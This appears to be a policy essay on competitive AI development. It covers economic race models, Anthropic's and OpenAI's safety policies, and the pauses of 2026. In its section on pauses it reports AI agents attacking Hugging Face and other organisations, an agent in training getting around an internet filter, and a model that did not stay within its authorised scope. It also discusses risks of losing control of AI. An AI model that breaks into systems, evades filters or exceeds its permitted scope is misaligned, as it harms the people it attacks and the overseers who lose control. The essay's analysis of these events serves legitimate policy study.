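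The best argument that the prize would be decisive is that AI could speed up its own development. If each generation of AI helps build the next, a lead of a few months might grow into one that nobody can close. The leader could then turn its scientific and economic advantage into military power.

Katzke and Futerman point out that winning the race would put rivals at the winner's mercy only under two conditions. The military gain must come very suddenly, because rivals could match a gradual one or intervene to stop it. It must also defeat nuclear deterrence, because a state that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons could resist the winner. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks nuclear powers could protect their weapons with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others worry that superintelligence could find hidden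 submarines and missile launchers, but nobody can test either view yet.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that being slightly ahead would be enough to dominate rivals. They imagine AI progress as a series of levels, where a state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but not one at level 29. Rivals can also stay close by training their own models on the outputs of the leader's models, or by stealing the leader's model parameters. AI companies cannot yet reliably prevent such theft by well-resourced states. A state that feared permanent defeat could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. Earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity took a long time to change the military balance, which gives some support to these doubts.

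The best open-weight models have so far been only months behind the best closed ones, which also supports the doubters. But people still directed most AI research during this period, so this is weak evidence of what a lead of several months would be worth if AI took over that work. Better security could also make theft harder. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that none of their arguments is conclusive.

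Their stronger argument is that the faster AI improves itself, the less time its developers have to check that they still control it, and a state that loses control of its AI has not won anything. Katzke and Futerman argue similarly that the prize is decisive only if capabilities jump, which is also when loss of control is most likely. If they are right, a larger prize comes with a greater risk of losing control, so it does not simply push states towards preemption.

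However, governments act on what they believe about the prize and the danger. A government that is sure of the prize but doubts the danger will race, even if the two really are linked. Roussel and colleagues think belief in the danger is growing. Their evidence includes expert warnings, polls and political steps such as President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and the founding of national AI safety institutes. But most of those political steps date from 2023 and 2024, and Trump has since repealed the order, so the trend in the United States is less clear than they suggest.

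Some officials might also accept the danger knowingly. Rendall and colleagues quote Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's warning that the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" could return in an AI race, and that officials could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control because they consider defeat worse. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, such officials have an enmity close to 1.

### Whether the United States and China are in such a race

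The AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that neither China's public statements nor its known investments support the view that it is racing to AGI. According to Rendall and colleagues, he concludes that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues think some of these actors believe the story, while others may be exaggerating. Technology companies do much of the lobbying.

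Other evidence suggests that the two governments were not in an all-out race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum noted in 2025 that governments invested relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many developers published their models. Rendall and colleagues added in October 2026 that neither country had imposed secrecy like that of the nuclear arms race, and that the United States had allowed some sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China.

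The evidence is mixed, though. The Trump administration put "Winning the Race" in the title of its 2025 AI plan, and its chip export rule of November 2026 was aimed mainly at Chinese companies. Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, has announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. This is a company's plan, but the Chinese government could take it up. A secret state project is also possible despite the lack of public evidence, although Katzke and Futerman think a project of the necessary size would be almost impossible to hide.

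Ó hÉigeartaigh's doubts are about China's intentions, and they could be right even if the prize is real. If China is not racing, the United States gains less by hurrying and may have time to offer and seek assurances. But in a trust game, a mistaken belief can start a race that neither country planned, because an American government that wrongly expects China to race will race itself, which gives China good reason to do the same.

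## What a safety rule achieves when it binds only some competitors

A government can impose a safety rule on developers in its jurisdiction, but not on their foreign rivals. Several economic models describe a race in which a rule binds only some competitors. Their results differ on how much the rule achieves, largely because the models are based on different assumptions about what a developer loses by coming second.

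### When a race needs a rule

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) compares developers who take precautions with developers who skip them. A careful developer advances at speed 1 and a careless one at a higher speed, s. Whoever finishes first wins a large prize, and developers who finish together share it. A developer who always skips precautions has a probability pᵣ of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. Over time, developers copy whichever approach earns more.

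When the race is short, the prize matters far more than earnings along the way. Two careless developers finish s times as fast as two careful ones, but each keeps its winnings only with probability 1 − pᵣ. They are therefore better off being careful when

pᵣ > 1 − 1/s

That is not enough to make them careful, because a careless developer takes the whole prize from a careful rival instead of half. Precautions spread by imitation only when

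pᵣ > 1 − 1/(3s)

If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%.

| Setback risk | Best for the developers as a group | What they do without a rule | Effect of requiring precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 78% | Precautions | Take precautions | None |
| 33% to 78% | Precautions | Skip precautions | Leaves them better off |
| Below 33% | Speed | Skip precautions | Slows useful work |

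The table covers a rule that binds every developer, but the same payoffs can be used to work out what happens when a rule binds only one of two. If winning alone at the careful speed is worth 100, then at a setback risk of 60% the unbound developer expects 60 from skipping precautions and 50 from taking them, so it skips them and beats the developer that follows the rule. At 70% it expects 45 from skipping them and 50 from taking them, so it takes precautions once it knows its competitor must. A rule for one developer therefore changes the other's behaviour only in the upper part of the middle region, from about 67% to 78%.

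Han and colleagues count only the developers' own gains and losses, not harm to the public. In their main model the setback hurts only the careless developer, and in an extension it also hurts the other participants. If the public bears much of the harm, requiring precautions could be worthwhile at a setback risk well below 33%.

Penalties can also restrict developers too much. In Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, careful developers can slow a careless rival by giving up some of their own speed. A penalty harsh enough to stop both developers makes precautions spread throughout the middle region. But penalizing every careless developer also suppresses useful risk-taking in the lowest region, as Han (2022) explains in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*.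 Punishing only developers who have broken a voluntary promise to be careful largely avoids this problem. The White House Accord includes such a promise but no penalty for breaking it.

### How much of the danger each developer counts

Developers can also choose how fast to develop AI. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models that choice in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a November 2026 working paper. The paper covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

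At full speed, each developer devotes 45% of its computing power to serving customers, 50% to research that makes models more capable, and 5% to research that makes them safer.

The danger is a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI. Its monthly rate, called the hazard, is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × Ḟ] × e⁻ˢ

F is how capable the best model is, and Ḟ is how fast that capability is rising. The first term, h(F), is the danger of having a model that capable in the world for a month. The second, k(F) × Ḟ, is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers. A year of safety research at the full-speed share cuts the later hazard to about 36% of what it would have been.

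A developer that goes slower reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it is exposed to the dangers of that level for more months. If safety research produced no knowledge, slowing down would only add danger, and there would be no reason to require it even under a rule that bound every developer.

The monthly hazards add up to a cumulative hazard, H, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e⁻ᴴ. A 75% chance corresponds to an H of about 1.39.

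If a rule makes all three developers in the model arrive a month later, none loses ground to the others, so the delay reduces the value of what they are working towards by only 0.25%. They gain from the rule if it lowers H by at least 0.0025.

A developer that delays alone for a month also lowers its odds of winning, which raises its loss to 2.75%. Only its own model becomes safer, so H falls by a third as much as it would if all three developers delayed. The developer will accept the month only if a delay by all three would lower H by at least about 0.083, which is 33 times the threshold under a common rule.

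### A common rule and restraint by one developer

Gan calculates the outcome of the race under different rules. The 16-month figure in the second row comes from applying the model's formula for arrival dates.

| Rule | Share of computing for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each must put 25% into safety, with no speed limit | 75% | 16 months | 53.6% |
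| Common speed limit, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common speed limit, no deadline | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The last row represents something close to a halt. The developers still finish in under six years because the model assumes that their computing power doubles every six months whatever they do. Over that time, it grows almost 3,000-fold. Companies that could barely use new chips for research might not buy so many.

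Restraint by a single developer achieves much less. If one developer adopts the 0.06% share on its own, its two rivals cut their capability research from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction a common rule would bring. Milder restraint does little better in proportion:

| Restrained developer's research share | Rivals' share | Risk if only that developer slows | Risk if all three adopt its share |
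|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

When one of three developers shows a little restraint, the other two slow down only if winning is worth more than three times what each company keeps regardless of who wins. If winning is worth less than that, they speed up. In Gan's main case, the value of winning is exactly at this threshold, so a government should not count on the slight help from rivals shown in the table.

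A rule can also bind two developers out of three. If the developers outside the rule stayed at 50%, the model's hazards would give these chances of catastrophe:

| Developers held to 0.06% | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| One | 61% |
| Two | 39% |
| All three | 6% |

Each additional developer bound by the rule lowers the risk by more than the one before, first by 14 points, then 22, then 33. When the danger is this high, removing one source leaves a good chance that another will cause the same disaster. A rule with one important gap therefore loses much of its value, although it still helps.

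In Gan's model, if every developer immediately published its findings on capability, nobody could get ahead, and developers would slow to the pace of a common rule even without such a rule. In practice, developers publish late and leave out a lot. The model also does not include criminals who could misuse the published findings or foreign rivals who could build on them.

### Safety gains spent on speed

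The compulsory 25% safety share is closest to what most governments have considered, since it requires safety work but doesn't limit speed. If the developers had kept capability research at 50%, the extra safety work would have lowered the chance of catastrophe to about 46%, according to the model's formulas. But safer AI systems make speed less dangerous, so the developers speed up, which cancels roughly a quarter of the reduction and leaves the chance at 53.6%. With the same safety share and a common speed limit, the chance would be 4.1%.

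The developers in this case put 25% of their computing power into safety and 75% into capability, which leaves none for serving customers. Real developers would be unlikely to do this, because customers pay for the computers. Gan doesn't include customer revenue in the developers' goals, so the model probably overestimates how much they would speed up.

Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord. Its audits may lead companies to do more or better safety work, which would lower the risk. But the Accord sets no limit on speed, so each company gains as much as before from going faster, and in the model the race does not slow down. The model does not measure how well the audits work. An audit would act as a speed limit if it found a serious flaw and the company's board delayed an AI model until engineers had fixed it, but the Accord lets the company decide whether to delay.

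Safety improvements can even raise the total risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) models two states competing to use a dangerous technology first. Each can wait, use a weaker version that it understands well, or use a stronger version that is more likely to cause a disaster for both.

Suppose the weaker version has a 2% chance of causing a disaster and the stronger one 20%, and a state considers 20% too dangerous. Researchers then cut the stronger version's risk to 10%. The state now finds it acceptable and switches, so the actual risk rises from 2% to 10%. If researchers had cut it to 1%, the switch would have made everyone safer. (The numbers are invented.)

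Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. They find that it reverses safety gains only up to a certain level of safety, beyond which every further improvement lowers the total risk. Bitter rivals reach that level sooner because they are already willing to use dangerous versions of the technology and have less room to become more reckless.

A developer required to spend more on safety can use the resulting gain in safety to move faster or build riskier models. Governments can prevent this by limiting how dangerous a model may be, provided that someone can measure the danger.

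### Where the numbers come from

Nobody has measured most of the quantities in Gan's model. The 18 months, the 75% and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The example also assumes that a strict safety regime would cut the risk to 40%. Gan treats that regime as a 12-month pause and uses it to work out how productive safety research must be. In a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), he writes that nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the hazard.

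Gan chose the 50% research share rather than predicting it, then adjusted how strongly the market rewards a head start until racing developers would pick that share. The model therefore shows what competition would have to be like to produce such a race, not that this race is under way.

If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%. The gap between racing and coordination then shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21.

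Under some assumptions, no reward for a head start makes developers settle on 50%:

- **Short takeoff.** Under about 13 months, each extra month at a dangerous level adds so much exposure that slowing down a little no longer pays. If the reward for a head start stays at its original level, developers put 95% into capability research.
- **Low danger.** If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, developers would go past 50% even with no prize for being first.
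- **Unproductive safety research.** The fit also fails if the 12-month pause would leave a risk above about 49%.

The second case may be the most relevant, since Gan cites surveys of AI researchers in which the median estimate of the chance of catastrophe is 5% to 10%. Those estimates do not assume a full-speed takeoff, so they are not directly comparable. But if they are roughly right for this model too, fast development can be explained without a prize for being first. None of the failures means that developers would be careful.

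### The number of rivals and how they respond

A strict rule may also change how many developers compete. In Gan's model, two racing developers put 11% into capability research and face a 53% chance of catastrophe, while four or five put in 95% and face an 81% chance. A strict rule might slow the race if it drove out one of three developers, leaving two, but could speed it up if it encouraged new competitors abroad.

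Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that when the number of firms is below a critical level, each firm can expect to gain from building AGI. Above that level, firms race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of disaster reverses at the same critical level. A limit on each firm's chips could therefore raise that risk. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that mergers, binding commitments or a cautious public developer can help in some circumstances.

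These firms cannot react to each other during the race. In Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms can react by changing speed at any time. The danger depends on how far the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, so slowing the leader lowers the danger at once, while slowing only the follower does not lower it.

Two thresholds for the danger of racing separate the possible outcomes:

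lower threshold = (1 − g)(α − β)

upper threshold = (1 − g)α

Here α is how strongly a firm's own capability raises its profits, β is how strongly its rival's capability lowers them, and g is the speed of safety progress as a share of the maximum speed of development. If α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1.

Below 0.5, two firms that start level cannot sustain restraint, because either would gain by racing. Above 1, the leader gains by holding back for a while even if its rival never does. Between 0.5 and 1, the firms are in something like a trust game, and either restraint or racing can last.

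Fudenberg and Koh work through a case at 0.9, with one firm slightly ahead. Against a rival that always races, the leader's payoff is 0.3448 if it races and 0.3396 if it waits until the rival catches up. Waiting lowers its payoff by only 1.5%, but provides only a short period of safety. If the rival will also hold back once it has caught up, waiting is the better choice. In this middle range, a rule that binds only the leader works if it changes what the rival does next.

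The threat of a renewed race can restrain both firms, but only if each notices quickly when the other speeds up. With g at 0.5, a firm that hides its progress for six months gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival can react. Outside evaluators working inside the firms could shorten the time it takes the rival to find out.

Threats are less effective in the 2020 model by Han and colleagues. Adding developers who copy their rival's last move does not make precautions more common, since a careless developer may have won the prize before anyone can retaliate. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model earn profits indefinitely, so they always have future profits to lose. Any policy that relies on rivals responding to restraint therefore depends heavily on whether AI development has a finish line.

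### From companies to countries

Governments, like companies, take into account only part of the danger they create. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states competing for a dangerous military technology. It finds that their races, too, are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly improves the chance of victory. In Gan's model, doubling the reward for a head start raises the risk from 75% to 81%, and halving it lowers the risk to 49%.

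Other results apply less well to governments. In the models by Gan and by Fudenberg and Koh, a company loses only its own business in a disaster, but a government also has citizens to protect. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint becomes easier when competitors count losses to society. But a government may also see defeating its rival as an end in itself, and in Stafford and colleagues' model, such hostility never lowers the risk and often raises it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest only in a footnote that their results might apply to the United States and China.

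The main difference is that a government can impose a common rule at home. One American law could bind Google, OpenAI and Anthropic together, so none of them would lose ground to the other two by obeying it. But they would still be racing foreign developers. Gan's model has no foreign developers, so its 6% figure for a common rule does not estimate what an American law would achieve.

### When one country's rule still helps

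A national rule does the most good if it binds the leading developer. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader alone determines the danger, so a strict rule that binds only a follower does not reduce it. A rule in the United States would therefore do more good than one in a country whose developers are a year behind.

Slowing the leader also helps its rival catch up, which can make a disaster more or less likely. Stafford and colleagues find that moderately hostile states with less capability wait until they catch up before using a risky technology, so catching up makes a disaster more likely. A bitter rival that is only slightly behind will cut corners to win, but becomes less dangerous once it has caught up. Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment weakly supports the idea that competitors who fall behind take more risks.

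A leader can slow down without losing first place if the delay is shorter than its lead. In Gan's model, if all three developers halved their capability research, they would finish about four months later and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 66%. Four months is also Epoch AI's estimate of how far the best open-weight models trail closed ones in general capability. If all three developers were in one country and foreign rivals were four months behind, that country could impose the cut alone and still finish roughly level. But a lead measured on today's models may matter more or less once AI does most of the research.

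A safety rule is easier to keep if it delays developers only briefly. With Gan's reward for a head start, a developer that arrives a month after two tied rivals still has a 32% chance of the prize, compared with 33% if it had kept up. If it arrives a year later, its chance drops to 17%. A rule that delays it by a few weeks would therefore give it little reason to leave or to lobby for repeal. In the short race of Han and colleagues' 2019 model, however, a careless rival that is only slightly faster takes the whole prize. If customers or armies reward a lead of a few weeks that heavily, even a rule that causes only a short delay is hard for one country to keep.

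## How AI developers have behaved under competition

The race models predict that a developer will hesitate to keep a burdensome safeguard that its rivals lack. In February 2026, Anthropic gave this as its reason for withdrawing its best-known safety promise. Yet later that year, Anthropic and OpenAI stopped valuable work while rivals carried on, and their chief executives called for the whole industry to slow down.

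### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, ties the company's safeguards to how dangerous its models have become. The original version required Anthropic "to temporarily pause training" if its safeguards fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The pledge applied regardless of what competitors did, but Anthropic removed it in a rewrite dated 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call the rewrite the policy's most significant update so far.

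In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic explains dropping the pledge as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic still lists the safeguards it thinks the whole industry needs, but adds that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It also concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", which means it dropped the pledge because of competition it expected.

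An appendix lists what Anthropic still promises. The first two promises apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace the company's whole research staff or double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, as long as it has a significant lead |
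| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at no greater cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

In the second row, Anthropic promises to hold back if everyone else does. This suits a trust game, but one careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the promise. The first row will rarely apply either, because American developers are seldom more than a few months apart. The table has no row for a close race against a careless rival, which is when Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts the most danger. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and it clarified in April that it remains free to do so at any time (Anthropic, 2026), but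 rivals cannot rely on that freedom as they could on a promise.

Supporters and critics disagree about how much changed. An Anthropic employee who had pushed for the rewrite wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, but accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression of a firmer promise. One critic replied in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could have written that condition into the pledge from the start, and that making an unconditional promise conditional was a massive change. The critic is right about what outsiders had reason to expect, but rivals may find a conditional promise more reassuring if the company keeps it than an absolute one it abandons under pressure.

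OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Relaxing safeguards in this way makes some sense for misuse, where the least protected model largely determines the risk, but much less for accidents, where each developer's own safeguards still affect the risk. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its safety rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*.

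### Pauses and withheld models in 2026

The companies showed more restraint in 2026 than these clauses would suggest.

| Step | Trigger | Length | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withholds Mythos | The model's skill at finding software vulnerabilities | February to June | General release of one model |
| OpenAI pauses training | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July | Two weeks in August; its largest planned run waited until 28 August | Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward, for models close to release |
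| Anthropic halts some training and testing | Followed its models' attacks on three organisations | Several weeks for the training, reported on 31 August | Riskier reinforcement learning; cybersecurity tests by outsiders |
| OpenAI pauses again | An agent in training got around an internet filter on 20 September | Until OpenAI is confident in new safeguards | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools |
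| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests | No new date announced in September | A public release planned for October |
| Anthropic delays its next model | No incident | At least six weeks, from November to January | Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Axios describe OpenAI's August pause, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes Anthropic's pause. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) describes the September incident, though the Associated Press linked that training pause to earlier cases in which agents had probed US government websites. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) covers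 GPT-6.1 Astra. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes Anthropic's November measures.

Rivals did not stop when a competitor did. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident that led to OpenAI's second pause. The model must have been almost finished before OpenAI paused, so its release does not show that Anthropic gained from the pause. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Anthropic's plans, reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. OpenAI itself still launched GPT-6 Astra in September after its August pause.

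Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos is the clearest case of a company giving something up. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in October that the decision had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If his own estimate is accurate, this was Anthropic's largest sacrifice for the sake of restraint. The company began withholding Mythos in the same month that it dropped its pledge to pause.

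The other pauses with a known length were short, and in Gan's model a delay of a few weeks barely lowers a developer's chance of winning the prize. A six-week pause is therefore consistent with an intense race. A company stopping for a year while its rivals continued would be much stronger evidence against the models.

Tech Trenches, a critical blog, points out that nobody outside Anthropic can check the November delay, because only the company knew when training was supposed to begin. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. The prospectus also warned investors that safety measures could slow the company's progress relative to competitors. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the blog accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something. Anthropic's staff transfers are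 also hard to fake. Mynavi News reports that the company has moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from teams that train and run its models, to safety and related work, and is moving more than 100 others.

The six-week delay did not stop Anthropic's business. Smaller research projects continued, and the company released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, although it is holding back some newer models until it can detect misuse better. Its shares rose about 7% the morning Amodei publicised the delay. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise may have had little to do with the delay, but investors did not treat the delay as a serious loss.

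### What explains the restraint

Law directly explains little of this behaviour. No American or European rule required these pauses, and the European Commission wrote to the two companies about their agents' attacks only in October. Liability better explains the pauses that followed an incident. A company whose agents break into other people's computers may face lawsuits, and Australia was considering whether OpenAI had committed an offence.

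Reputation gave the companies another reason to be cautious. Businesses are unlikely to give an agent access to their systems if it sometimes goes beyond its instructions, so OpenAI could have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it was a poor product. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and it recruits people partly on its record of caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says those companies then become much more interested in those practices, an effect he calls a "race to the top".

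Anthropic's November delay is better evidence that a developer feared its own next system, because no incident had forced the company to act. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei "emphasized" this point. Part of the delay was to protect the new model's parameters from theft, which also protects Anthropic's lead. The rest was to make the model behave as intended, which that commercial motive does not explain.

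In 2026, AI developers' concerns about liability and reputation usually favored the same decisions as their fear of their own models, so these motives are hard to separate. If a company found a dangerous flaw in a profitable model and nobody outside the company knew, liability and reputation would give it little immediate reason to stop. Its decision would then depend on how much it feared the model.

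### Amodei's plan and his rivals' replies

In September, Amodei (2026) asked for a slower pace across the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, but gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

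His plan has three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Outside experts work inside each company with access like an employee's. They check that it follows its own safety practices, during training as well as before release.
- **Coordination between democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

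Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators immediately and has since begun working with some. The other two steps require rivals to cooperate. Amodei notes that some of the most useful kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support.

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on "the need to pace the frontier", in the words of Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, and promised to accept embedded evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right" without endorsing any particular measure. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Mark Zuckerberg was the exception, implying that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and citing Meta's decision to delay a model, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says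 Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

These executives could support the general idea without giving anything up. The promise to accept evaluators was more specific, but it does not slow anyone down. This is roughly what the race models predict, since a developer will accept a much longer delay if its rivals must accept it too.

In November Amodei turned the plan into principles for an American law. Developers would have to assess risks when they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, as well as before release. Government or government-approved testers would examine the models, and authorities could stop developers from training or using one that posed an unacceptable risk. After a large advance in capability, a developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve the next generation, to give people time to study it. A few hours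 later, UA.News reports, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far superintelligence could exceed human intelligence.

Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait of 14 days as an experiment, with an exemption for safety and security research. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate and wants development to stop. He supposes that there might be six more generations of models between the start of rapid self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, while six of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. The actual delay would be shorter in both cases because people and older models could keep working during the waits.

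### Slowing down without losing a lead over China

Amodei opposes a complete halt partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he said it was "absolutely correct" that China would "jump ahead" if America slowed itself down. He now thinks American companies can slow down, but only as much as their lead over Chinese companies allows. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that he wants that lead to be "as large as possible".

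Amodei hopes that slowing down could provide "an extra year or two" for safety research before models reach critical levels of capability. But Freedom Bunker reports that he also says American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. That lead is too short for the slowdown he would like, unless it grows or Chinese developers slow down as well.

Amodei believes the United States could widen its lead over the next three to five years. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) lists the measures he supports to achieve this, including limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and action against smuggling and the theft of model parameters. But he fears that dangerous agents could arrive within a year, which means much of the benefit may come too late for the slowdown he wants now.

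ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that a slowdown would shrink the American lead less than people usually assume. It puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind, but 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American work. They train models on the outputs of American models, copy efficient methods and use published or stolen ideas. If American companies kept each new model private for six more months, Chinese developers would also have to wait longer to learn from it.

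Withholding a model in this way does not slow development. The company could still use it internally, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents caused their incidents during internal use. Limits on computing power or automated research would slow development, but ChinaTalk expects that American companies would then lose a chunk of their lead.

American developers might be able to give up some of their lead over China. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's. Each further step in capability takes a multiple of the computing power of the last, so halving America's advantage to about 8 times would reduce its lead from four doublings to three. This calculation assumes that both countries use chips equally well, but Chinese developers are known for needing fewer. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, draws the opposite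 conclusion from a lead of six to nine months, saying that "every month counts".

The chip limits also make Amodei's third step harder. Stan reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026) that China's commerce ministry attacked the essay as soon as it appeared. Proposing mutual restraint alongside a plan to widen America's lead gives Chinese officials reason to doubt that America would hold back. But if China would never agree to slow down anyway, the chip limits do little harm, and they give American companies more time to be careful.

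In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but argues that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. Like Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, he questions whether a small lead would bring domination. If a Chinese lead is less dangerous than Amodei thinks, American companies could slow down for longer than their current lead over China.

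### Whether the leading companies want to burden cheaper rivals

Companies that call for safety rules may also hope to protect their business. Kumari cites a Fortune report that Chinese models can handle about 75% of the engineering tasks tracked by one measurement company, at around a fifth of the cost of American models. Many of the Chinese models are also open-weight, so customers need not pay the developer. Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that it was "very suspicious timing" to ask for a slowdown just as these models were undercutting American ones. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, warned against letting the companies form a "safety cartel".

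Brivael Le Pogam, a startup founder quoted by Freedom Bunker, made a similar complaint about Amodei's November plan. He argued that only companies with large legal teams could cope with such rules, so the leading companies would in effect write them and keep newcomers out. The plan applies only to companies at or near the frontier, so it spares most startups but would still affect a newcomer that was about to catch up.

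One way to judge the charge is to ask who would pay for each proposal.

| Amodei's proposal | Who would probably bear most of the cost |
|---|---|
| A wait before a new model helps to build the next | The leading developers, including Anthropic |
| Evaluators with access like an employee's | The leading developers |
| Liability for careless harm, even when a company follows the new rules | Developers with the most customers |
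| A power to stop models whose safeguards do not match their abilities | Open-weight developers, who give up control of a model at release |
| Limits on chip sales to China | Chinese developers |

The first three proposals are hard to explain as an attempt to exclude rivals. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi quotes Amodei's view that a federal law should mostly set a minimum that states can exceed, and that compliance should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company that wanted rules mainly for its own benefit would more likely ask for the opposite. OpenAI and Google did ask the White House for relief from state rules in 2025.

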